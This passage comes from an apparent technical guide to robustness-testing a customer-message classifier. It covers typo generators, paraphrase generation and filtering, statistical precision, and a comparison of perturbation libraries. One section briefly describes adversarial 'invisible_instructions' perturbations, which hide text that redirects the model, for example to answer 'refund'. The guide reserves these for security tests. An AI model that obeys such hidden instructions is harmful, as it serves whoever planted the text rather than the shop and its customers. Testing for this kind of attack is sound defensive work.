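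People make far fewer errors than this, at least when they copy text. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences on their own phones, with autocorrect if they normally used it. Their uncorrected error rate was 2.3%, measured as the number of single-character edits needed to restore the original, divided by the length of the text. At that rate, a typical volunteer would leave one or two characters wrong in the 12-word message, which has 71 characters including spaces. Brittlebench changes about nine times as many.

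Other studies fall between the two. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, swap or delete 5%, 10% or 20% of characters to see whether the word that most influences a model's decision stays the same. Zhao and colleagues set the number of typos as a share of the number of words. The settings are easier to compare on the same message:

| Source | Setting | Effect on a 12-word message |
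|---|---|---|
| Palin and colleagues, human typing | 2.3% of characters | 1–2 wrong characters |
| `phone_typos` | 10% of words | 1 typo |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10%, 40% or 70% of words | 1, 5 or 8 typos |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 5%, 10% or 20% of characters | 3, 7 or 14 edits |
| Romanou and colleagues | Half of words, half of their letters | About 15 wrong letters in 6 words |

The human rate is per character, so it must be converted to a per-word rate before it can be used as an `intensity`. If errors occurred independently in each letter, about 11% of five-letter words would contain at least one (1 − 0.977⁵ ≈ 0.11). Real errors tend to cluster, for example when autocorrect inserts the wrong word, so the share of affected words would be smaller. The function's default of 0.1 is therefore reasonable, though perhaps slightly high.

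However, the volunteers were copying sentences rather than writing their own. They could see the correct text, had been told to type accurately and had come to a website for practising typing. Palin and colleagues also excluded anyone with more than 25% uncorrected errors. They cite a field study in which 12 people left about two words uncorrected per session of roughly 34 keystrokes. That would be around a third of the words, although 12 people are too few to establish a general rate.

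The shop's own 500 messages are better evidence than either study. They came mostly from phones, so they already contain customers' typos, and someone can count the misspelled words in 200 of them. If 8% of words are already misspelled, a test at an intensity of 0.1 measures the effect of roughly doubling the number of typos.

Heavy settings are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't predict how often customers will run into them. Romanou and colleagues found that two large open models became less accurate as typos accumulated. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a similar test that put typos in 1 to 16 tokens of questions the tested models could answer correctly. Larger models stayed more accurate than smaller ones but still got worse. The shop could run its test at intensities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and use the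 setting closest to its customers' actual typo rate to estimate how often they will see failures.

The effect of a given typo rate also depends on the task. At a rate of 10%, the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did without typos. On multiple-choice reading questions, their average score fell from just over 50 to about 45. Sorting messages into three classes is more like the first task, so the shop may see little change at realistic typo rates.

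### Random edits and real mistakes

Zhao and colleagues compared their keyboard-based generator with a simpler one that made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language each read 30 sentences, half from each generator, and said whether the typos looked natural. In English, they rated an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences as natural for the keyboard-based generator and 4.8 for the simpler one. The German averages were 8.9 and 5.3. Many sentences from the keyboard-based generator still looked unnatural, but two thirds of the sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, which few people would reach by accident.

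The models also did better with the keyboard-based typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models' training data contained similar human typos. If so, a test with uniformly random edits will overstate the effect of customers' typos. The 18 models were open and had at most 13 billion parameters, so the difference could be larger or smaller for the commercial model the shop uses.

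An older result suggests the opposite. When Moradi and Samwald tested BERT on classifying questions, its score fell from 90.4 to between 76 and 79 with random letter edits, but to 58.4 with common misspellings. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the misspelling method changes words on a list while the others change randomly chosen words, so the methods may have altered different numbers of words, or words of different importance. BERT is also much older than the models in Zhao's study and was trained on far less data.

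Testers can collect real typos instead of imitating them. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) takes more than 40,000 typos from Wikipedia edits and inserts them into test data. The collection contains few misspelled names, because such errors are uncommon in Wikipedia articles. This gap would matter to a shop, whose customers often type their own names and the names of products. Wikipedia contributors also write in a different setting from customers on their phones.

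Jain and colleagues used only neighbouring keys and doubled letters, because they needed typos just as a comparison for retokenization. That is enough for a comparison, but the shop wants to make a claim about its customers. It could list the misspellings in its old messages and use `slip` for words that aren't on the list. Also running a uniformly random version would show how much the realism of the typos matters for its model.

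### Where typo tests go wrong

The earlier rule was to protect anything that affects the answer and that a reader couldn't restore. Typos break this rule in ways that are easy to miss.

A typo can change one unit into another. On a phone keyboard, m is directly below k, so one slip turns "2 kg" into "2 mg", a millionth of the weight. `phone_typos` protects "2kg" but not the "kg" in "2 kg". This error doesn't matter for sorting messages, but it would for a model that calculates postage. The team can add its units to `PROTECTED`.

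Numbers written as words need protection too. Zhao and colleagues exclude digits and words such as "three" and "hundred", and accept that this makes the typos slightly less realistic. Their rule also excludes any word that contains a listed word. If the shop copied this rule and listed "one" and "ten", it would also protect "phone" and "often", so the shop should match whole words only.

A typo can turn one name into another. If a customer hits h instead of j, "Jan" becomes "Han", and a model that looks up customers could then return the wrong person, even though the result is correct for the name as typed. Dropping a letter can also create a negation, as when "now" becomes "no", but the unit test on protected words catches these cases too.

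Romanou and colleagues keep typos out of equations. Code is even more sensitive to errors, because one wrong character in a function's name can stop the program from running. If the model then fails, the tester learns how it handles broken code rather than how it handles typos in a request.

Jain and colleagues therefore restrict typos to the natural-language part of each prompt. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in MMLU, they change only the text of the question and leave the system prompt and answer-format markers as they were. In HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, they change only the docstring, the description of what the function should do. The function's name, inputs and indentation stay the same. They do the same for a version of GSM8K that asks for Python code.

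A docstring can contain code as well as natural language. In one HumanEval task, the docstring includes sample calls to the function `generate_integers`. A typo in one of these calls could make the function's name differ from its name in the code. To prevent this, a tester can leave unchanged every word in the docstring that also appears in the code.

### Other languages and scripts

For another alphabet, the team would change `ROWS` to match the local keyboard. A German layout, for example, swaps y and z and may have separate keys for ä, ö and ü. Without this change, `slip` would never alter an umlaut, because `ROWS` doesn't contain any.

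Even a correct keyboard layout may not produce natural typos. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people judged the keyboard-based typos significantly more natural than those from a simpler generator in most languages. In Arabic, they slightly preferred the simpler generator, rating 6.6 of its 15 sentences natural against 6.0 for the keyboard-based one, but the difference could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues advise caution about their Arabic results. A team that adds a language should ask a few native speakers to check the output before running the test.

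Chinese needs a different method because many people type it in pinyin, which spells out the sound of Mandarin in Latin letters, and then pick characters from a list. A typical mistake is to pick the wrong characters for the right sound. HELM imitates this by replacing characters or words with others that have similar pinyin. In Stanford CRFM's example, 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new mobile phone") becomes 我想买一部新收集 ("I want to buy a new collect"). The words for "mobile phone" (shǒujī) and "collect" (shōují) have the same letters in pinyin and differ only in tone, which HELM ignores by default.

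A Chinese typo of this kind contains only correctly written characters, so it is always a real-word error or an odd combination of real characters. It may not produce any rare tokens, because "collect" is as common a word as "mobile phone". The model has to detect that the word makes no sense in the sentence and infer which similar-sounding word the customer meant.

This also makes it harder to keep the meaning. "Parcek" is obviously a mistake, but a wrong Chinese word can fit the sentence and change the customer's request without looking like a mistake. HELM's mix of Chinese perturbations uses a typo probability of only 0.05. A low setting makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so someone who reads Chinese still has to check the changed messages.

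## Paraphrase transformations

Customers also word the same request in different ways, and adding typos to a test input can't reproduce that variation. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two pieces of language that have the same meaning but can use different words and structures. For example, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases that share no words.

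Rewording changes much more of the text than a typo does. Tran measured this with edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, relative to their length. The median was 0.13 for transformations that alter characters and as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model. Changing this much text makes it easier to alter the customer's request by accident.

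### Five ways to reword a message

Suppose a customer writes "parcel still hasn't come. if it's not here by friday i want my money back". The shop labels the message "delivery" because the customer wants a refund only if the parcel hasn't arrived by Friday. The rewrites below are invented.

| Method | Rewritten message | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | package still hasn't arrived. if it's not here by friday i want my cash back | "Cash back" can also mean a discount |
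| Syntactic rewriting | i want my money back if the parcel that still hasn't come isn't here by friday | The refund comes first |
| Round-trip translation | The package has still not arrived. If it is not here until Friday, I want my money back. | "By" became "until" |
| Free rewriting by a language model | I'm still waiting for my order. Could you make sure it gets here by Friday, or else refund me? | The customer now asks the shop to act |
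| Human rewriting | still no sign of my parcel, refund me if it doesnt turn up by fri | New abbreviation and a missing apostrophe |

Synonym substitution replaces single words, usually with synonyms from a thesaurus. A thesaurus lists synonyms for different senses of a word, so a program may replace a customer's "parcel" with "plot", which is a synonym only when "parcel" means a piece of land. In Wahle's example, "financial institute" can replace "bank" when someone deposits money there, but not when a boat is tied up on it. Some programs instead choose words with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is used. Opposites such as "early" and "late" occur in similar sentences, so they often have similar embeddings too.

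Syntactic rewriting keeps most of the words and changes the grammar, for example by reordering clauses or splitting a sentence. The main danger is that a condition or negation gets lost or attaches to the wrong part of the sentence. For example, if a customer asks for a refund only under some condition and the rewrite drops the "if", the message becomes a request for a refund now, and the correct class changes to "refund".

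Round-trip translation translates the message into another language and back. Errors come from words in the other language that have two meanings. German, for example, uses "bis" for both "by" and "until", and "wenn" for both "if" and "when". The translation also tends to add capitals and correct spelling, so the result looks less like something typed on a phone.

A language model can reword a message freely, which gives the most varied results, but it may add a detail, drop one or change the tone. It can also imitate the more restricted methods. Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-4o for three versions of each question: one with different words, one with different grammar and one with no restriction. The shop could do the same to find out whether changes in vocabulary or grammar cause more failures.

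People write the most realistic paraphrases, but at two minutes each, 500 messages would take almost 17 hours. Writers who can see the original may also copy its wording. The team can avoid this by giving them only a description of the situation ("your parcel is late, you need it by Friday and otherwise you want a refund") and asking them to write to the shop.

### Rewording the instruction or the message

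The shop's team can paraphrase its own instruction, such as "Sort this message into refund, delivery or other", to see how much the results depend on wording that it chose once and can change. It can also paraphrase the customer's message to see how much they vary with each customer's choice of words.

The two tests also need different amounts of data. Each new instruction applies to all 500 messages, so testing ten instructions produces 5,000 answers but covers only ten ways to word an instruction. Rewording each message once gives 500 examples of how customers might word a request.

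*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open models on 500 examples per dataset with five versions of the prompt, including a paraphrase and a reordered instruction. It measures sensitivity to prompt wording as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across four of the versions. The shop can use the same measure for its instructions.

A team that tests several instructions will want to keep the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, and that rankings were especially unstable when the evaluation budget was small. If the shop tries ten instructions on 50 messages, the top one may have won by chance.

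### A study of 26 paraphrase types

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on kinds of rewording, which tested paraphrased instructions. It used 120 tasks from 24 families, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, with 200 examples per task. A specially trained version of GPT-3.5 paraphrased each task's instruction in 26 ways, grouped by what changed, such as word forms, vocabulary, grammar or text structure. The experiment then ran the original and the 26 paraphrases on five open models: two sizes of Llama 3, Command R+, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 7B. That makes 120 × 200 × 27 × 5 = 3.24 million combinations of prompt, example and model.

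They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Changes in vocabulary had the largest median gain, 1.26%, followed by changes in grammar at 1.19%. Across all types, the median gain was 1.16% and the median loss 0.87%.

The paper's headline gains are much larger, from 2.8% for Llama 3 70B to 13.4% for Gemma 7B, but they include only the paraphrases that scored higher than the original. Suppose the original scores 0.50 on an example and four paraphrases score 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. The paraphrases average 0.50, the same as the original, but the median of the two higher scores is 0.575, which counts as a 15% gain. Random variation alone would produce a gain, so these figures show what someone might achieve by choosing paraphrases well, rather than the typical effect of rewording.

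The effects varied widely between models and tasks. Changes to word forms improved Command R+'s summaries by 23.6% but worsened Llama 3 8B's by 16.4%. No single type of paraphrase consistently improved accuracy across tasks, so a test that uses only one type could easily miss a weakness.

Some of the paraphrases also gave the model new information. One added "concise" before "headline" in "generate a headline (title) for this article", and the score rose from 0.60 to 0.78. Another replaced a request to determine how people feel about a text with one that named positive, negative and neutral as the possible answers. A model may do better with these instructions because they are more specific. The study is therefore better evidence that wording has unpredictable effects than that any kind of rewording helps. Its models are also now more than two years old.

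### Generating and filtering the rewrites

The shop mainly wants to test its customers' wording, so it will paraphrase the messages. It uses a language model to write most of the paraphrases, with a prompt that lists what must stay the same:

```text
Rewrite the customer message below in five different ways.
Keep every number, date, name and product.
Keep every negation and every condition ("if", "unless", "or else").
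Keep what the customer wants and how strongly they want it.
Do not add facts, greetings, apologies or reasons.
Write the way a customer types on a phone. Do not correct the
spelling or make the request clearer than it is.
Return one rewrite per line.
```

The prompt leaves out the correct class on purpose. If it included the class "delivery", the generator might use that word or a similar one and make the message easier to classify.

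The prompt asks for five candidates because some will be unusable. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes the same approach, with GPT-5.2 as the generator: produce several rewrites and keep those that preserve the meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, first remove rewrites that barely differ from the original. They divide the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and keep only rewrites that score below 0.8. In Python, counting each distinct word once:

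```python
import re

def words(text):
    return set(re.findall(r"[\w'’]+", text.lower()))

def overlap(a, b):
    a, b = words(a), words(b)
    return len(a & b) / min(len(a), len(b))
```

For the parcel message, the free rewrite has an overlap of 0.33 and the round-trip translation 0.67, so both pass. The synonym version scores exactly 0.80 and fails. The syntactic version scores 0.87 and also fails, even though its grammar is quite different, because the measure ignores word order. If the team wants to test grammar separately, it should not apply this filter to the syntactic rewrites.

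The team should then check that the remaining candidates still mean the same as the original. Faghih and colleagues do this with an LLM judge and a model that tests whether each text implies the other. From the candidates that pass, the team picks one at random. It should not look at the shop model's answers first, since choosing a rewrite because it causes a failure would make the test a search for failures instead of a random sample.

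Some messages may have no usable rewrite. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used Qwen3 14B to write up to ten versions of each question. The model repeatedly failed on two questions, so a fixed rule swapped the capitalized words on either side of "and" instead. The shop could also fall back on a simple rule, or skip such messages.

### Freezing the results

A seed makes `phone_typos` repeatable, but it can't guarantee the same output from a language model on another company's servers. The same prompt may return different text later, and the provider may update or withdraw the model. Tran's guarantee of reproducible output for *perturber* excludes all 16 rewrites that use a language model.

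The team should therefore generate the paraphrases once, save them and use the same file for every model it tests. Otherwise, when a new model scores two points higher, the team can't tell whether the model improved or the paraphrases became easier. Each line of the file holds one rewrite and a record of how the team made it:

```json
{"id": 217,
 "source": "parcel still hasn't come. if it's not here by friday i want my money back",
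 "paraphrase": "still waiting on my parcel, want a refund if it isnt here by friday",
 "generator": "model name and exact version", "date": "2026-10-05",
 "prompt": "rewrite_v3.txt", "temperature": 0.8,
 "candidate": 2, "passed_filter": 4, "checked_by": "AK"}
```

The temperature controls how much randomness the generator uses. In the actual file, each record takes up a single line, and a few lines of code turn the file into a transformation for CheckList:

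```python
import json

frozen = {}
with open("paraphrases.jsonl", encoding="utf-8") as file:
    for line in file:
        row = json.loads(line)
        frozen[row["source"]] = row["paraphrase"]

pairs = Perturb.perturb(messages, frozen.get)
```

`frozen.get` returns `None` for a message that has no paraphrase, so CheckList skips the message. If the team corrects a paraphrase, it should save the file under a new version number and rerun all the models.

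### When the paraphrase is easier than the original

A language model asked to reword a clumsy message tends to tidy it, whatever the prompt says. If the shop's model then does well, it may be because the message became easier to understand. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why GPT-4o's paraphrases affected most models far less than typos did. They also suggest that models may handle text written by a model better than text written by a person, but they tested neither explanation.

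Suppose the shop's model correctly classifies 450 of the 500 original messages. Rewording the messages causes 20 new errors but also fixes 15 old ones, because the new text is clearer. The outcome changes for 35 messages, but accuracy falls only from 90% to 89%, which makes the model look almost perfectly robust.

Faghih and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation when they tested 13 models on factual questions and maths problems. They compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the versions. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two results differed on 16% of the questions, but accuracy differed by only half a percentage point.

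Their data also allow a rough check on whether a model does better on its own wording. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and was one of the 13 models tested. On the maths problems of GSM8K, its average accuracy was 5.3 points lower across all versions than on the original wording, which was the median drop for the 13 models. Similarly, Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost more than the other models on paraphrases by GPT-4o, which is also from OpenAI. Neither study compared two generators, so this is only weak evidence against such an advantage.

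It provides even less evidence about clarity, because benchmark questions are usually well written and a generator can't make them much clearer. The shop's customers write on phones, and their messages leave much more room for improvement.

### Controls

The simplest control is a version of each message with corrected spelling and punctuation but the same wording. Suppose the shop's model scores 90% on the originals, 94% on the corrected messages and 91% on the paraphrases. Rewording seems to raise the score by one point compared with the originals, but it lowers the score by three points compared with the corrected messages. The second comparison is fairer if the paraphrases are as tidy as the corrected messages.

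A second generator, preferably from another company, shows whether the result depends on who wrote the paraphrases. It is most informative if the team also tests a second model. In this invented example, the shop's model and generator A come from one company, and the comparison model and generator B from another:

| Accuracy lost | Paraphrases by A | Paraphrases by B |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's model | 1 point | 4 points |
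| Comparison model | 4 points | 1 point |

Each model's score drops less on paraphrases from its own company's generator, which suggests a preference for that generator's text. If both models lost one point on A's paraphrases and four on B's, the likelier explanation would be that B's paraphrases are harder or change the meaning more often.

Human paraphrases address both concerns, and the shop doesn't need them for every message. Customer service staff could paraphrase 100 messages, and the shop could compare the model's score on those with its score on the generator's paraphrases of the same messages. If the model loses one point on the generator's versions and six on the human ones, the generated test is too easy. With only 100 messages, though, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

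The team can also choose rewrites that match the original in length and reading level. A common measure of reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school year a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The parcel message has 15 words, two sentences and 19 syllables, which gives a grade of 2.3. The formal rewrite "I have not yet received my order. Should it fail to arrive by Friday, I would like to request a refund." has 21 words and a grade of 3.7. A candidate closer to the original on both measures would be a better choice. The formula is unreliable for a single short message because one long word can shift the grade considerably, so the averages over all 500 messages matter more.

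Wahle and colleagues checked for similar confounds in their instructions. For Llama 3 70B, the average correlation between the score and the change in length, word order or vocabulary was 0.02. They also searched a web corpus of 350 billion tokens for the text closest to each instruction, and found that successful paraphrases were generally no closer to it than the originals. This makes length and familiar phrasing less likely explanations for their results, but a correlation near zero can hide opposite effects on different tasks.

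### How many paraphrases to use

Recent work offers only indirect guidance on how many paraphrases a stable estimate needs. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) drew samples of 4 to 128 prompts from TruthfulQA and repeated each draw 500 times. Its estimates of instability levelled off by 16 prompts for five of the six kinds of change it studied, but those prompts were different questions rather than paraphrases of one question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), estimates of how a model behaved on a question stabilised after about 20 samples, and the study used 30 to be safe. Those samples were repeated trials, which also vary because of randomness in the model.

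For the shop, the answer depends on what it wants to estimate. Let pᵢ be the share of acceptable rewordings of message i that the model gets wrong. With N messages and k paraphrases of each, the standard error of the overall failure rate, which is its typical error due to chance, is

√((B + W/k) / N)

Here B is the variance of pᵢ between messages, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation between rewordings of the same message. More paraphrases reduce only the part that comes from W.

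Suppose a fifth of all messages fail on half of their rewordings and the rest never fail. The failure rate is then 10%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05.

| Messages | Paraphrases of each | Total paraphrases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.0 point |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.95 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

Doubling the number of messages and writing one paraphrase of each gives the same precision as writing ten paraphrases of each original message, with a fifth as many paraphrases in total. If the shop has more labelled messages, or unlabelled ones for an invariance test, it should use those before writing more paraphrases of the same messages.

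Finding out which messages are fragile takes many more paraphrases per message. If a message fails on half of its rewordings, the estimate of its failure rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten paraphrases and 11 with 20. The shop could start with one paraphrase of every message, then write 20 more for the few messages where sensitivity to wording matters most.

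## What a library of perturbations covers and leaves out

The shop's team now has its own function for typos and a file of paraphrases. Before it writes another transformation, it should check whether a suitable one already exists. GEM likewise advises contributors to NL-Augmenter to first read the list of existing transformations, including those still under review. The team should also check what a transformation does, because libraries use the same names for different edits.

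### What an entry contains besides code

If the team shared `phone_typos`, another company would need to know more than how to call the function. A complete library entry could look like this:

```yaml
name: phone_typos
version: 1.0
edits: letters in the user's message, except in numbers and negations
parameters: intensity, from 0 to 1, default 0.1
seed: changes which typos appear
expected effect: the class stays the same
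languages: English, on a QWERTY phone keyboard
origin: written by the shop's team
licence: free to use, including commercially
```

The expected effect of a perturbation depends on the task. A typo shouldn't change the class of a message, but it should change the output of a spelling checker. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and listed the expected output for each. The most common expectation is that the output stays equivalent, and the second most common is that it differs. Some relations are more specific, such as one for sentiment analysis in which replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger.

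The seed field prevents duplicate tests. A transformation that puts the whole text in capitals gives the same result for every seed, so running it with five seeds repeats the same test five times.

A transformation's origin and licence matter because its data can have stricter terms than its code. Tran wrote an entry for *perturber* that adds a persona to the prompt, using descriptions from the PersonaHub collection. PersonaHub's licence allows only research use, so a shop could not have used the entry legally, and Tran left it out of the public release.

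*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2023) also tags each transformation by whether it always preserves the meaning, possibly changes it or always changes it. Other tags cover grammar, readability and how natural the result looks. People assign the tags by hand, and the tags don't predict how hard a test will be. On a set of movie-review sentences, a RoBERTa model lost an average of 9.8 points with 22 transformations tagged as always preserving the meaning, but only 5.5 points with 20 tagged as possibly changing it. This may be because edits to single letters leave the meaning clear to a reader but disrupt the model's input more than a change of vocabulary does.

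### How perturber works

Tran, a researcher at IBM, presented *perturber* in October 2026. A tester gives it a text, the name of a perturbation, its parameters and a seed, and gets back the changed text. *perturber* doesn't run the model under test or calculate a score.

Each call makes one kind of change. The same call always returns the same text through any interface, except when a language model does the rewriting. Tran compared the output of the Python library and the web service 378 times and got identical bytes each time, so a team working in another programming language can reproduce a Python user's test data.

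The public catalogue has 68 perturbations in 11 families. Tran's tests covered 11 more perturbations, apparently the withheld persona entry and ten optional versions of Brittlebench's perturbations.

The table gives one example from each family that leaves the task unchanged. Most of the example texts are invented.

| Family | Entries in scope | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | `baseline` | None, for comparison |
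| Word level | 15 | `apostrophe_drop` | "it hasn't come" → "it hasnt come" |
| Character | 11 | `upper_case` | "where is it" → "WHERE IS IT" |
| Formatting | 6 | `line_wrap` | Breaks lines at a fixed width, even in mid-sentence |
| Schema | 6 | `reorder_enum` | refund, delivery, other → other, refund, delivery |
| Normalization | 6 | `abbreviations` | "e.g. tuesday" → "for example tuesday" |
| Padding | 3 | `new_lines` | Adds line breaks before and after the text |
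| Context | 1 | `emotion_prompt` | Adds a phrase such as "I'm really eager to know" |
| Paraphrasing | 9 | `register_shift` | "where is it" → "Could you tell me where it is?" |
| Reasoning | 2 | `negation_paraphrase` | "it is late" → "it is not on time" |
| Adversarial | 0 | None | Every listed example adds hidden instructions |

The schema family is unusual because it changes something a customer never sees. Developers can force a model to answer in a fixed format by supplying a JSON Schema that describes it. The shop's schema could list its three class names. Reordering them doesn't change which answers are permitted, but the model may favour whichever name comes first. This test belongs with those that change the developers' instructions.

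### Why some entries are out of scope

Tran marks eight of the 68 entries as out of scope because they add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. One of them, `invisible_instructions`, adds text that a person can't see but the model still receives. Suppose the hidden text tells the shop's model to answer "refund", and the model does. A failure rate that averaged such cases with misread typos wouldn't show how often either kind of failure happens.

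The entries remain available for security tests, and anyone running a robustness test can filter them out by scope label. Tran doesn't supply a standard selection from the other 60 because each study needs a different one.

The in-scope label doesn't hold for every task. The entry `number_format` is in scope because "1000" and "1,000" are the same amount, but it could turn order number 48213 into "48,213", which a program that looks up orders might not find. Putting text in capitals is harmless in most messages but changes a password. A team therefore has to judge scope again for its own task.

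HELM includes some perturbations that change the correct answer on purpose. In Stanford CRFM's example, a passage about *The Fate of the Furious* mentions planned sequels. The original question is whether the film is the last movie, and the answer is no. Changing the question to whether it is the first of multiple movies makes the answer yes. Such pairs, called contrast sets, catch faults that invariance tests miss, such as a model giving the same answer to every input. They take more work because someone has to supply a new correct answer for each changed text.

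### Six collections compared

| Collection | What it edits | Expected relation | Languages | Reproducibility | Adding an entry | Latest release or paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perturber | Words, characters, layout, schemas, phrasing | Same answer for entries in scope | Mainly English | Same seed gives same text, except for model rewrites | Registry entry | Paper, October 2026 |
| NL-Augmenter | Mostly single sentences | Varies, with tags for changed meaning | Mainly English, listed for each entry | Seed in each class | Python class, five test cases and a review | Paper, 2023 |
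| HELM | Words, spaces, names, dialect | Same answer, except for contrast sets | English and Chinese | Probabilities documented, no seed setting listed | Python class | Undated documentation |
| TextAttack | Words and characters, often chosen by a search | Set by the goal function | English, with recipes for French, Spanish and Chinese | Random seed setting | Python class | Version 0.3.11, August 2026 |
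| Brittlebench | Words, added context, padding, phrasing | Same correct answer | English benchmarks | Default settings published | Addition to its code | Paper, October 2026 |
| LLMorph | The input text, but not the instructions | Listed for each relation | English test data | No seed for edits made by a language model | Function or prompt, plus a JSON entry | Paper, March 2026 |

A paper's date doesn't show whether its code still runs, so a team should also check when the code was last changed.

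The number of entries is a poor measure of coverage because libraries divide up edits differently. LLMorph's catalogue has 191 relations, NL-Augmenter has 117 transformations and *perturber* has 68 perturbations. Cho and colleagues count replacing nouns with synonyms and replacing verbs with synonyms as two relations, while Tran's `realistic_typos` combines eight kinds of mistake, from keyboard slips to missing spaces, in one entry.

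LLMorph includes a catalogue of 191 relations for 24 tasks and a tool that implements 36 of them. A tester would have to program the other 155 from their descriptions. The catalogue has 17 relations for text classification, the shop's task, but the tool's four built-in tasks are question answering, inference between sentences, sentiment analysis and finding relationships between people or things. According to Cho and colleagues, users can add a task by writing its prompt in a JSON file, so the shop could still use the tool.

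A large number of relations for a task doesn't mean that many researchers have studied it. Sentiment analysis has the most relations, with 32, but 20 come from a single paper. The 24 relations for translation come from 14 studies.

The choice also depends on how much of the test a team wants to build itself. *perturber* only returns text, so it suits a team that already has code for running its model. Brittlebench extends the lm-evaluation-harness, an existing program for running benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues designed Brittlebench to work with any text-based task in the harness, so a team that already uses the harness can run the same questions with and without perturbations.

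### Two tests called "typos"

Suppose two companies each report that their model loses two points with "10% typos". The first uses HELM's typo perturbation, which gives each letter a 10% chance of changing to one from a nearby key, so a five-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one typo (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The second uses `phone_typos` at an intensity of 0.1, which changes about one word in ten. The two results look the same, even though the first company's model was tested on roughly four times as many misspelled words.

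Typo perturbations can also differ in the kinds of edit they make. HELM's only replaces letters. `realistic_typos` can turn "What best describes skin?" into "Whaft best describeSS skin?", which adds letters and capitalizes some. LLMorph's catalogue lists keyboard mistakes, misspelled words and swapped letters as three separate relations, so a study could use any of them and reasonably call it a typo test.

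Other perturbations also share a name but work differently. HELM's synonym perturbation turns "This was a good movie, would watch again" into "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". Tran's version is meant to choose synonyms that fit the word's meaning in the sentence. A model could do worse on HELM's version simply because the text makes less sense.

Tran proposes that researchers cite a perturbation as they would a dataset, giving the library, its version, the entry's name, the parameters and the seed. For comparison with earlier results, *perturber* can also run ten of Brittlebench's perturbations through Brittlebench's own code. Tran wrote new versions of the same ten, so users can check whether the new code produces the same output as the original for a given seed.

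Shared definitions only help if other researchers adopt them, and *perturber* is very new. Adopting them also wouldn't make results from different datasets comparable. Publishing the changed texts is a stronger solution because it shows exactly what the model received. This works for public benchmarks but not for customers' private messages. The shop could apply the same published entry to its own messages and to a public dataset, then release only the changed texts from the public dataset.

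### Gaps in the catalogues

Researchers have written perturbations that these six collections don't include, such as Zhao and colleagues' typo generator for twelve languages. Several common situations have little or no coverage in any of the six.

Libraries cover languages other than English unevenly. NL-Augmenter includes keyboard typos for Indian languages and for Chinese typed in pinyin, and an entry for mix-ups between French and English keyboard layouts. HELM can replace Chinese words with synonyms and convert simplified characters to traditional ones. Many of *perturber*'s word-level entries depend on English, such as those for contractions, British spelling and pairs like "their" and "there". Another language may therefore have a typo test but no test for confused words. Cho and colleagues searched only papers written in English, so their catalogue may lack relations published in other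 languages.

For dictation, the closest entries swap words that sound alike or insert hesitations and filler words. In HELM's example, a filler changes "jumps over the lazy dog" to "jumps over probably the lazy dog". These entries imitate how people speak and some transcription errors, but none of them leaves out part of a sentence or reproduces the mistakes of a particular speech recogniser. The shop could get realistic errors by having people read 100 messages aloud in a noisy room and running the recordings through the software its customers use.

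Libraries barely cover multi-turn conversation. Each call to *perturber* takes a single text. LLMorph's catalogue has 12 relations for dialogue, but many apply familiar edits, such as swapped letters or back-translation, to the user's input or to a description of the persona the model should adopt. In real conversations, a customer may also split one request across three messages, correct a typo in the next message or return to an earlier question. The team could test split requests by dividing a message at its commas and checking that the final answer stays the same.

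Most entries also suit short texts better than long documents. A few relations in LLMorph's catalogue shuffle or remove paragraphs, but the texts in Cho and colleagues' experiments averaged 19 to 182 words, depending on the dataset. Settings chosen for a short message can introduce far too many errors into a long document. At an intensity of 0.1, `phone_typos` would put about 2,000 typos in a 20,000-word contract. A more useful test would use two copies of the contract, one with a single typo in the clause that contains the answer and the other with a single typo elsewhere. Documents also have their own kinds of noise, such as a page header that ends up mid-sentence when someone copies text from a PDF.

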